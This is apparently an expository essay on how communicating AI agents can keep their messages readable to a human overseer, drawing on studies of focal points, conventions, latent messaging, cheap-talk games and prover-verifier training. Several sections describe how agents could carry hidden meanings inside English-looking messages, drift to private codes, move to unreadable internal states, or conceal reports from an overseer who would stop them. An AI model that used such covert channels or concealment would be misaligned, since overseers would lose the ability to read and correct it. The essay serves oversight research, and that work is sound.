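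Brevity and readability conflict only slightly in Du and colleagues' results. They say that GLC used substantially fewer bits in total than every other method in an easier version of the search, but in their table the compressed code without language used 10% fewer bits than GLC, though GLC finished sooner. They also say that gradually increasing the weight λ_R produced a more compressed code. But each message took 32 bits with or without the increase, so all the savings came from finishing in fewer steps.

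Du and colleagues also varied the weight on human language, λ_A. In the search without vision, agents took 9.94 steps at a weight of 0.1, 9.62 at 0.5 and 10.21 at 1. In a harder game about defusing bombs, the highest weight was best, at 20.85 steps. Of the three weights in the search, they report a readability score only for 0.5, so the results don't show how readability changed with the weight. GLC's lead over LangGround in the bomb game is also uncertain. GLC took 14.9 steps in the main comparison and LangGround took 19.1, but GLC's best result with a fixed weight, 20.85, was slower than LangGround's.

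### English on the surface

A message can read as English to the overseer while the receiver responds to something other than its English meaning. Suppose the scout sends "room clear" when a room is empty and "the room is clear" when the floor is about to collapse. Both messages are good English and mean the same thing to the overseer, but the second robot has learned to stay out whenever it hears "the". Neither a language-model penalty nor a score for similarity to human messages would catch this hidden warning.

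GLC's design allows such a code. One network converts each symbol into the embedding used to find an English sentence, while the receiving agent processes the symbol with another. Many of the 2³² possible symbols could lead to the same sentence but make the receiver act differently. The best check is to replace each message with one that has the same ordinary meaning but comes from someone who doesn't know the agents' habits. If the receiver acts as before, it was relying on the meaning.

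Tucker and colleagues' test with human descriptions partly does this. The workers could not have put the agents' private signals into their descriptions, so the receivers' 70% success must have come from what the descriptions had in common with the tokens. The fall from 93% is harder to interpret, because the receivers may have missed private details in their partner's messages, or the workers may have described the images differently.

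Du and colleagues paired two trained agents with one language-model agent that wrote in English. In the search without vision, these teams averaged 14.23 steps with GLC agents, 15.52 with LangGround agents and 20.21 with agents that didn't communicate. This suggests that at least one side understood some of the ordinary meaning in the other's messages. But each average comes from only 24 episodes with widely varying results. In the bomb game, teams with LangGround agents were also slower than teams whose compressed code had no tie to language.

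Toquebiau and colleagues found a reason to doubt that agents rely on the English meaning of messages that lie close to English. They built their own version of LangGround and formed teams from agents trained in separate runs. Receivers that relied on the English meaning should have understood unfamiliar partners fairly well, but these teams' success fell about as much as that of teams whose codes had no tie to language. Unfamiliar habits of movement may explain part of the drop, and each message in this version had only four numbers, which may be too few to represent English well.

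The evidence is strongest for Toquebiau and colleagues' own agents, which sent actual words. Teams that used the oracle's descriptions throughout training did as well as teams that wrote their own, so any private information in the agents' wording did not visibly help. The researchers also placed trained agents in an empty grid and manually sent them direction words. The agents generally became more likely to move in the named direction, though the effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to go left.

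None of these studies fully rules out a second code. Toquebiau and colleagues did not replace a trained team's messages with equivalent ones mid-game, and their manual test covered only four words. With so few words, their agents had little room for hidden meaning. Agents that write whole English sentences have much more, because they can vary the wording in many ways an overseer would ignore.

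## Whether language models find the same things salient as people

Agents built on language models have learned from human text, so they may link red with fire before anyone trains them to signal with a lamp. A designer might therefore skip the penalties and labelled examples and offer the agents signals that stand out to people, but this works only if the same signals stand out to both the agents and the overseer. Since the 1960s, economists have studied what stands out to people, and researchers have recently given language models similar tests.

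### Focal points

If two people win a prize only by naming the same side of a coin, most say heads. If they have to name the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although they would win with any number they both chose. Random choices would match only one time in a hundred. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such choices, which he called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

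*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) builds on a distinction between levels of salience that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden drew in 1994. *Primary salience* is what comes to a person's mind, *secondary salience* is what they expect to come to the other person's mind, and *Schelling salience* is what stands out as a solution to the problem of matching. For example, two people must pick the same plant from four roses and a cactus. One of them may like the yellow rose best and expect the other to think of the red one, but still choose the cactus because it is the only option that isn't a rose.

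A designer who relies on salience assumes that the agents and the overseer find the same things salient, at whichever level the agents use. If the agents all choose the odd one out while the overseer expects them to choose the popular favourite, the agents will understand each other but the overseer will misread them.

### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for a study published in 2010. Each city had its own 14 questions. The three instructions were to pick an option, to guess what a partner had picked, and to try to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to do the same. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. The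 main results cover seven models whose weights anyone can download.

The researchers measured agreement with the *coordination index*, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If n players answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten people choose among five prizes, and seven pick money, two chocolate and one a trophy. The index is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.49. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2.4. The normalised index averages 1 when people choose at random and reaches 5 when everyone picks the same prize.

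One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose money. Their normalised index was 4.33, so two of them chosen at random would have matched 87% of the time. The models' index was 2.71, so they would have matched 54% of the time, and their most common answer was chocolate.

The table gives the normalised index averaged over all questions for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

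| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed much more than people did when nobody was trying to match. People caught up when they tried to match, because they set aside their own tastes, while the models' answers changed less. Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly did better than the models in Nottingham, referring to the seven models taken together. The Llama models alone agreed more than people did, and the Qwen models only slightly less.

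Some of the models' agreement may come from the order of the options, since the researchers found that models often chose whatever came first. If they pooled results from the three orders, and each order began with a different option, a model that always chose the first of five options would score about 1.6. That is higher than people scored when picking, even though always choosing the first option requires no shared idea of what stands out.

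When Aharon and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of two open models from OpenAI, agreement stayed the same or fell. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the shuffled list. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while models frequently chose 1979, the only prime number. More reasoning gives a model more ways to find something special about an option, which may lead it away from what people notice.

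### The same score with different answers

The coordination index compares models with models and people with people, so it doesn't show whether a model and a person would choose the same thing. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match favoured Florida by a wide margin, with a normalised index of 2.88. When a prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models scored 2.86, but they mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. An overseer who compared only the two scores would wrongly expect the models to choose Florida as people do.

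Aharon and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under the coordination instruction, the mixed group's normalised index was 0.54 lower than people's own in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. People alone scored 2.18 in Nottingham, so the mixed group scored about 1.31. If the mix was even, a quarter of its pairs consisted of two people, a quarter of two model answers, and half of one of each. Two model answers can't score below 1 on average, because random choice already gives 1. The score for a person paired with the model was therefore at most

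(1.31 − 0.25 × 2.18 − 0.25 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.03,

which is practically chance. But the prompt had told the model that its partner was another language model, so this result doesn't show how well it could match a person when it tried.

### A prompt about culture

Another prompt did ask the model to match a person. It told the model that it and its human partner were both from the same city, either Nottingham or Amsterdam, and that it should choose what the two of them would like as people from that city. With this prompt, the Llama models' coordination score rose from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. The Qwen models' score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. The mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B also improved, scoring 0.09 below people alone in Amsterdam and 0.49 below in Nottingham.

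The prompt's effect varied by question. Given a choice of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. With the prompt, models that had been divided between two answers chose it nearly every time. The prompt didn't help with Florida. With the list of years, GPT-oss-120B at high reasoning effort often chose 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, but people in Nottingham wouldn't necessarily choose that year.

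Aharon and colleagues attribute the improvement to culture, but the prompt also changed the partner from a model to a human and told the model to consider what people like. A designer who wants a readable code could still make all three changes by describing the overseer to the agents. The designer would then need to test the signals on that overseer, because the prompt can also lead agents to choose local facts that the overseer doesn't have in mind.

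Models and people seem to share some focal points without any such help. In one bargaining game, two players separately decide, without talking, how to divide the disks on a 9 × 9 board between them. A player gains a disk's value if both assign it to that player, and both players lose a fifth of its value if they disagree. Pairs of people scored a combined 51.5 points in Aharon and colleagues' reconstruction of an earlier study. A language model paired with people's recorded choices reached a combined score of about 61, whichever side it played. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives every disk to the nearer player, and that program scored even higher with the same people. Models and people apparently both use distance as a cue, though people's lower scores may partly reflect greed rather than a failure to see the same solution.

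The result was weaker for terrain. Models had to use a map to predict where 65 lost hikers had been found, and prompts about salient features, such as trail junctions, reduced the average error by at most 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged, after seeing the answer, that the hiker's location stood out, the best prompt reduced the error from 2,580 metres to 2,410.

### Questions with no list of answers

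Listing options can make one of them stand out, so Ballestero and colleagues used 12 open questions, such as ones asking for a colour or a city. They put the questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 models. Some participants were told only to give a valid answer, others to match a partner of their own kind, and others to give a different answer from their partner. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

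| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the models' high agreement without any incentive *primary monoculture*, and the changes the models make when agreement is rewarded or penalised *strategic monoculture*. Incentives make the most difference for letters and numbers. The models chose E 8% of the time when any letter would do and 50% of the time when they had to match, perhaps because E is the most common letter in English text. They chose the number 1 6% of the time without the need to match and 79% with it. People who had to match chose A 73% of the time and E 6%, and the number they chose most often was 2.

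In the matching task, the most common answer differed between people and models on eight of the 12 topics. When choosing a month, people favoured November and models favoured January. The researchers ran the study with people on 24 November, so they may have chosen the current month because they could expect their partners to think of it too. A model that isn't given the date can't use that cue, however much human text it was trained on.

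People and models could still match even if their favourite answers differ, because each group's favourite may be popular with the other. Ballestero and colleagues never paired people with models, but they published each group's five most common answers and the share that gave each one. Multiplying the two groups' shares gives an estimate of how often a random person and a random model would agree.

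| Topic | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Two people agree | A person and a model agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose, 84% | rose, 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Colour | blue, 60% | blue, 82% | 44% | 54% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% | 54% | 37% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 30% | 26% |
| Car maker | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 29% | 23% |
| Disease | cancer, 51% | influenza, 33% | 28% | 12% |

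Over all 12 topics, a person and a model would agree about 30% of the time, almost as often as two people. This is far better than the chance-level match in Nottingham, although the questions were different and the Nottingham estimate came from one model, while this one averages 16. Coming close to the human rate is also less impressive than it looks, because two people who can't talk don't match very often. An overseer who understood only 30% of the signals could not supervise effectively.

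Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that their partner was "another person". The models' written reasoning took this into account, but agreement between copies of the same model rose by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not report whether the answers moved closer to people's.

Because the models often agree with each other, an overseer can ask a copy of the agents' model what it would choose, instead of relying on her own sense of what stands out. Two copies still disagreed in 28% of matching attempts, so the answers would give her only a first guess at the agents' code.

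### How groups of models settle on a name

All of these choices are made once, without feedback. Agents that work together for longer can also build up salience of precedent, as the urn learners did. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how this happens in groups, usually of 24 copies of one model. In each round, two random agents chose a letter from the same set, usually of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told in the prompt that it belonged to a group.

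With each of the four models tested, groups of agents came to use a single letter. Three of the models needed about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of 200 agents also agreed. But groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the preferred letters differed between models. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start.

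A group could favour one letter even if its members began without a preference. In a game with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always repeated their letter after a success and switched after a failure. By the third round, 56% of choices were M. An agent that had chosen M while its partner chose Q, and then Q while its partner chose M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

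Unlike urn learners, these models don't treat the signals as interchangeable, even when they start without a preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. A designer can't detect it by asking one agent which signal it prefers, because the preference appears only after agents play with one another.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the agreement described there. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that an agent can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game. When they asked the models about the prompt, every response described a game between two players. The models' advice for such a game was to keep repeating the first successful choice, which would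 make agreement across the group harder. The models were therefore unlikely to be simply replaying a known result, though they may still have borrowed parts of their strategy from texts about such games. For a designer, the origin of the bias matters less than whether it favours the code that the overseer can read.

### Seeding a readable name, and losing it

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group gives up a name it has settled on. They began with groups in which every agent remembered only successes with one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. It ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48 running Llama 3, to 67% with Llama 2. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

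Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when they contained no committed agents. A perfect record of success with that letter was not enough to make a group keep using it, because an occasional deviation was more likely to lead towards the stronger letter.

Suppose a designer deploys 24 rescue robots that all run the same language model, and fills their memories with successful uses of "red" for fire. If "red" is the stronger name for that model, the convention should last. If it is the weaker one, a single faulty robot that always says "green" might convert the others, or they might switch on their own. Their success rate would dip during the switch and then recover, so an overseer who checked only the usual success rate could miss the change and keep interpreting messages by the old code.

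The designer should therefore test whether the readable name lasts, as well as whether the robots can learn it. She could start one group on that name and another on its likely rival, let both run, and then add committed robots until each group switches. If several names are equally clear to the overseer, she should choose the one that is hardest to overturn. She could also keep some committed robots in the group to defend the readable name, but against a strong rival they might have to outnumber the ordinary robots. She would have to repeat these tests for a new model, since the strength of a name varied between models.

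The players in these studies tried to choose the same option. None of them had to pair signals with states and acts, as a sender and a receiver do when they build a code for many states. A readable code needs salient pairings, such as red with fire. People can't work out what a blue lamp should mean just from the fact that blue stands out among colours.

Choosing the most salient signal for each state separately can also lead to pooling, since red may be the natural choice for both a fire and an injured person. Even without such conflicts, if a model and an overseer agreed on the signal for each of ten states 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would share the whole code only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

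## Why the overseer's place outside the game matters

Even if the agents and the overseer begin with the same code, they share it only as long as the agents have no reason to change it. A designer who uses salience to keep a code readable relies on four premises:

1. Several codes earn the agents the same reward.
2. Salience decides which of these codes they adopt.
3. The agents keep that code during further training.
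4. The overseer reads the code as the agents use it.

Premise 2 held for urn learners after enough practice, but less reliably for neural networks. Premise 4 fails when people and models detect different things. Premises 1 and 3 depend on how being read affects the agents' reward. Being read may have no effect on it, producing readable messages may lower it, or avoiding being read may raise it.

### When agents are indifferent to being read

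The robots' lamps satisfy premise 1, because all six signalling systems earn the same payoff. Premise 3 is also fairly safe, with three lamps for three states. To switch from code 1 to another, the robots would have to go through a period of failed rescues.

A spare lamp removes this protection. Sobel notes that when messages are free, an unused message can become a synonym for one in use without changing anyone's payoff. Suppose the scout also has a blue lamp that it never lights. The second robot's response to blue can then change without affecting either robot's payoff. If the second robot comes to respond to blue with the extinguisher, the scout can switch from red to blue for fires. Red is then unused, and the response to it can change in the same way.

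| Stage | Fire | Injured person | Clear | Unused lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yellow | green | blue |
| 2 | blue | yellow | green | red |
| 3 | blue | red | green | yellow |

The robots succeed every time, but an overseer who learned the code at stage 1 will mistake an injured person for a fire at stage 3. Urn learners are unlikely to change their code this way, because the scout's fire urn is full of red balls. A neural network is more likely to, because training on other signals can change its response to an unused one. Spare signals help agents avoid pooling, but they also make a code easier to change, and English has many spare words. This is one way language can drift without any reward for drifting.

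When the agents are indifferent, even a small reward for readable messages can hold the code in place, because no other reward opposes it.

### When readable messages cost more

Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer messages take more computation to write and read. Suppose a successful rescue earns 1, a readable message takes 12 tokens, a private one takes 3, and each token subtracts 0.01. The readable code then earns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 per message, and the private code earns 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. Premise 1 is false because the private code earns 0.09 more per message. A reward for readability must exceed 0.09 per message to make the readable code the better choice.

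Salience could still lead the robots to start with the readable code. If the scout then switched to a private message that its partner didn't know, it would save 0.09 but lose the rescue. Neither robot gains by making the whole change alone.

But they can get there in small steps. Dropping "the" from a message saves 0.01, which is worthwhile if it causes less than one extra failure per 100 messages. The partner sees every message and can keep up with each change, but an overseer who checks the messages once a month may no longer be able to follow them.

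Agents can also agree on a change by discussing it, as the commercial models in *GlossoGen* could between rounds. The weaker models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, did not develop their own languages even with a tight budget and the same discussions. So if one model keeps to English, a designer can't assume that its stronger successor will. Researchers have also begun to study languages that agents invent outside such experiments, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

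*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested compressed messages between two agents that both ran Gemini 3.1 Pro. The messages used 39% fewer tokens, and the agents scored 96.6%. The messages were harder for people to read but still contained the information the agents needed.

A reward that exceeds the saving may not produce full readability, because agents can choose messages that are only partly readable. Suppose the robots earn a bonus for each message that the overseer reads correctly. She understands 90% of the 12-token messages, 80% of the shortened 6-token ones, and 30% of the private ones. The table gives the robots' average earnings per message.

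| Message | No bonus | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, 12 tokens | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| Shortened, 6 tokens | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Private, 3 tokens | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the robots do best with the shortened messages. They switch to the fully readable ones only if the bonus exceeds 0.6. If the overseer checks one message in 100, chosen at random, the bonus has to be 100 times as large to have the same average effect.

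It may be easier to make readable messages shorter. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' compact codes to expert jargon and reports that putting messages into a structured format, without any training, improved accuracy and saved tokens. If the designer gave the robots a standard five-token form that the overseer could read, the private code would save only 0.02 per message instead of 0.09.

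### Messages without words

Text is also slow, because the sender must write it token by token and the receiver must process it again. Several groups therefore let language models exchange the numbers they compute internally. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this work, compares three kinds of content. Embeddings represent individual tokens and carry the least information. Hidden states, which a model computes between its layers, also reflect the surrounding text. A KV cache, the memory a model uses to refer back to earlier text, carries the most information.

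*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes hidden states from one agent to another instead of written messages. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, report early experiments in which cache messages were 8.5 times as fast as text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), cache messages outperformed both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and pairs of Qwen3 models.

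Other evidence is less favourable. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal messages matched text but never beat it. It also reports that agents in deployed systems still exchange text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an audit that separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of the message's content. Each effect could be positive for one size of model and negative for another. As with the lamps, a higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the information in the message.

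The disadvantage for an overseer is clearer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* points out that a third party can no longer read the exchange. Salience can't help her, because she has no associations with a list of thousands of numbers. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains models so that text can be reconstructed from their cache messages. An overseer could read that text, but the receiver acts on the cache, which may contain details that the reconstruction leaves out.

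### When agents gain from not being read

An overseer who understands a message may stop a mission or refuse a request because of it. If that lowers the agents' reward, they benefit from sending messages the overseer can't understand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mathew and colleagues that badly specified rewards can lead language models to hide information in their text.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a milder conflict, in which the sender and receiver agree roughly, but not exactly, on what should happen. Suppose the overseer decides how long the robots may search a building. The right time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and only the robots know it. The overseer wants to allow exactly that time, but the robots earn the most if they get three minutes more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own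 ideal time.

If the overseer believed exact requests, robots that needed 20 minutes would ask for 23. Once she learned to subtract three minutes, they would learn to ask for more. Only rough messages remain believable, and with these numbers there can be at most three.

| Time needed | Message | Time the overseer allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 minutes | "short" | 4 minutes |
| 8 to 28 minutes | "medium" | 18 minutes |
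| 28 to 60 minutes | "long" | 44 minutes |

Robots that need exactly 8 minutes want 11, which is seven minutes from both 4 and 18, so "short" and "medium" suit them equally well. Robots that need 28 minutes want 31, which is 13 minutes from both 18 and 44. Within each range set by these boundaries, that range's message is the best one to send. If the robots wanted 15 or more extra minutes, no message would be believable. Sobel shows more generally that, under standard assumptions, the two sides can communicate more when their interests are closer.

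This is pooling, with messages in plain English. The overseer already understands every word, so more familiar words would not tell her anything more. The robots leave out the detail because of how they are rewarded.

Evidence can inform the overseer even when the robots' claims are worthless. Suppose the robots always want as much time as possible, so the overseer can't trust what they say, but they can prove how long they need with scans they can't falsify. Robots that need the full hour will show their scans. The overseer then knows that any robot that hides its scan needs less, so those that need 59 minutes gain by showing theirs, and the same reasoning applies to each shorter time. Sobel attributes this result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It holds only if the robots can prove every case, and they can't prove a suspicion or a plan.

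### Talking to two audiences at once

The robots usually address their messages to each other while the overseer listens in. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a sender who can speak to two receivers together or separately. Its examples are firms, politicians and bosses, and it doesn't discuss AI, so treating the overseer as one of the audiences is an inference.

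Suppose a room is either on fire or clear, and the scout gains 1 whenever the second robot does the right thing. If the overseer learns of a fire, she stops the mission, which costs the robots an amount *c*. Speaking only to its partner, the scout has every reason to be honest. Speaking only to the overseer, it has no reason to report a fire. If both hear the same message and understand it alike, an honest report of a fire changes the scout's payoff by

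1 − *c*,

compared with saying that the room is clear.

If *c* is 0.4, the scout gains 0.6 by being honest. It tells the overseer the truth because its partner needs to know, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If *c* is 3, the scout loses 2 by being honest, so it conceals the fire even though its partner then fails. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of one audience ruins communication with the other.

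Discipline works only if the overseer can read the message. When *c* is 0.4, the scout would earn 1 in a fire, instead of 0.6, by using a code that only its partner understood. Premise 1 is therefore false even in the favourable case, and salience would have to outweigh the private code's advantage of 0.4 in every fire.

The designer could reduce *c* by compensating the robots for missions that the overseer stops. At *c* = 0 they would be indifferent to her reading their messages. But the compensation has to be about right, because if being stopped earned them 2 more than continuing, the scout would gain by reporting fires in clear rooms.

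In their two-state model, Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender with reason to be honest to each audience in private also has reason to be honest to both in public. The result doesn't hold in general. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible kinds of information and found cases where the sender could communicate in private but no public message was believable. Robots that report on many kinds of room might therefore be honest with each listener separately but not with both together.

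### Rewarding a reader's understanding

A designer can bring the overseer into the game by making the agents' reward depend on whether a reader understands their messages. People are too slow to read every training message, so a smaller model can take their place. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to solutions to school maths problems. It defines a legible solution as one that is clear and easy to check.

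A model was first rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This is evidence against premise 3, because the model started with a legible style, learned partly from human-written maths, and lost it even though being understood did not lower its reward.

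They then added a small model, the verifier, trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier judged correct. In the "helpful" role, its solutions also had to be correct, while in the "sneaky" role they had to be incorrect. The verifier trained on both kinds in the next round, so it had to learn to spot mistakes rather than reward a confident style.

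By the end, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the success rates at about 60% for the prover and about 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

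Kim and Lee divided the work between two models to try to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. One model solved the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrote the solution. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They did not test the solutions on people.

In the two-robot example, a reader model could try to name the state of the room from the scout's message alone. The scout would earn a bonus when the reader was right. The reader must already know the ordinary meanings and keep using them throughout training. If it learned alongside the robots, it could learn code 6 as easily as code 1. Kirchner and colleagues restarted their verifier each round from a model trained on human text, including mathematics.

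If the robots kept their private code and the overseer read only a translation, she would depend on the translator to leave nothing out. The designer should therefore give the second robot only the translation as well. She and the second robot would then have the same information from the scout, though the robots would again have the burden of the longer text.

### A model is not a human reader

A code that a small model can read may still be unreadable to a person. Kirchner and colleagues provide some evidence that training for the model's benefit also helps people. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, as would be expected if they relied on similar cues to the verifier. But the result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. All the tests used easy maths problems with fairly standard solutions,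 and people judged whether a solution was correct, not what one agent was telling another.

The choice of reader, here the verifier, also matters. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover produced strong performance but poor legibility. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct, they found no significant improvement in people's judgements. A designer should therefore reward messages that the reader interprets correctly, rather than messages that win the reader's approval.

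Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small models could use the written reasoning of 12 larger ones. They showed the small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The most accurate larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness to the small models, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. The researchers say that the highest-performing models were the least useful to weak readers, though the correlation between accuracy and usefulness across all 12 was only moderate (−0.39).

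Different small models ranked the 12 in nearly the same order. That makes the measure reliable, but it doesn't show that people would give the same ranking. Models' answers are often closer to one another's than to people's, as with their preference for the letter E. If the reader model shared such a preference with the agents, it would reward a code that the overseer would misread.

The designer can limit this risk by having people read a random sample of new messages throughout training. If the people's score falls while the reader model's stays high, the agents are adapting to the model rather than to people. The designer can then replace the reader model or base part of the reward on the people's score.

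### Changing partners

The designer can also favor readability without a separate reader by giving the scout new partners that understand ordinary English but not its private code. Using the earlier figures, the scout earns 0.88 with the readable code, whoever its partner is. If a share *n* of its messages go to newcomers, and private messages to them always fail, it earns an average of 0.97 − *n* with the private code. The readable code is therefore better once newcomers receive more than 9% of the messages.

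This works only if the scout can't tell who is listening. Otherwise it can speak English to newcomers and use the private code with its old partner. The newcomers must also not learn the private code, because once they do, they give the scout no further reason to use English. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that even models too weak to invent a language could learn an existing one, and that newcomers asked what terms meant, more often when a term's meaning couldn't be worked out from its parts. The designer would have to keep replacing the newcomers, or clear their records before they learn the code.
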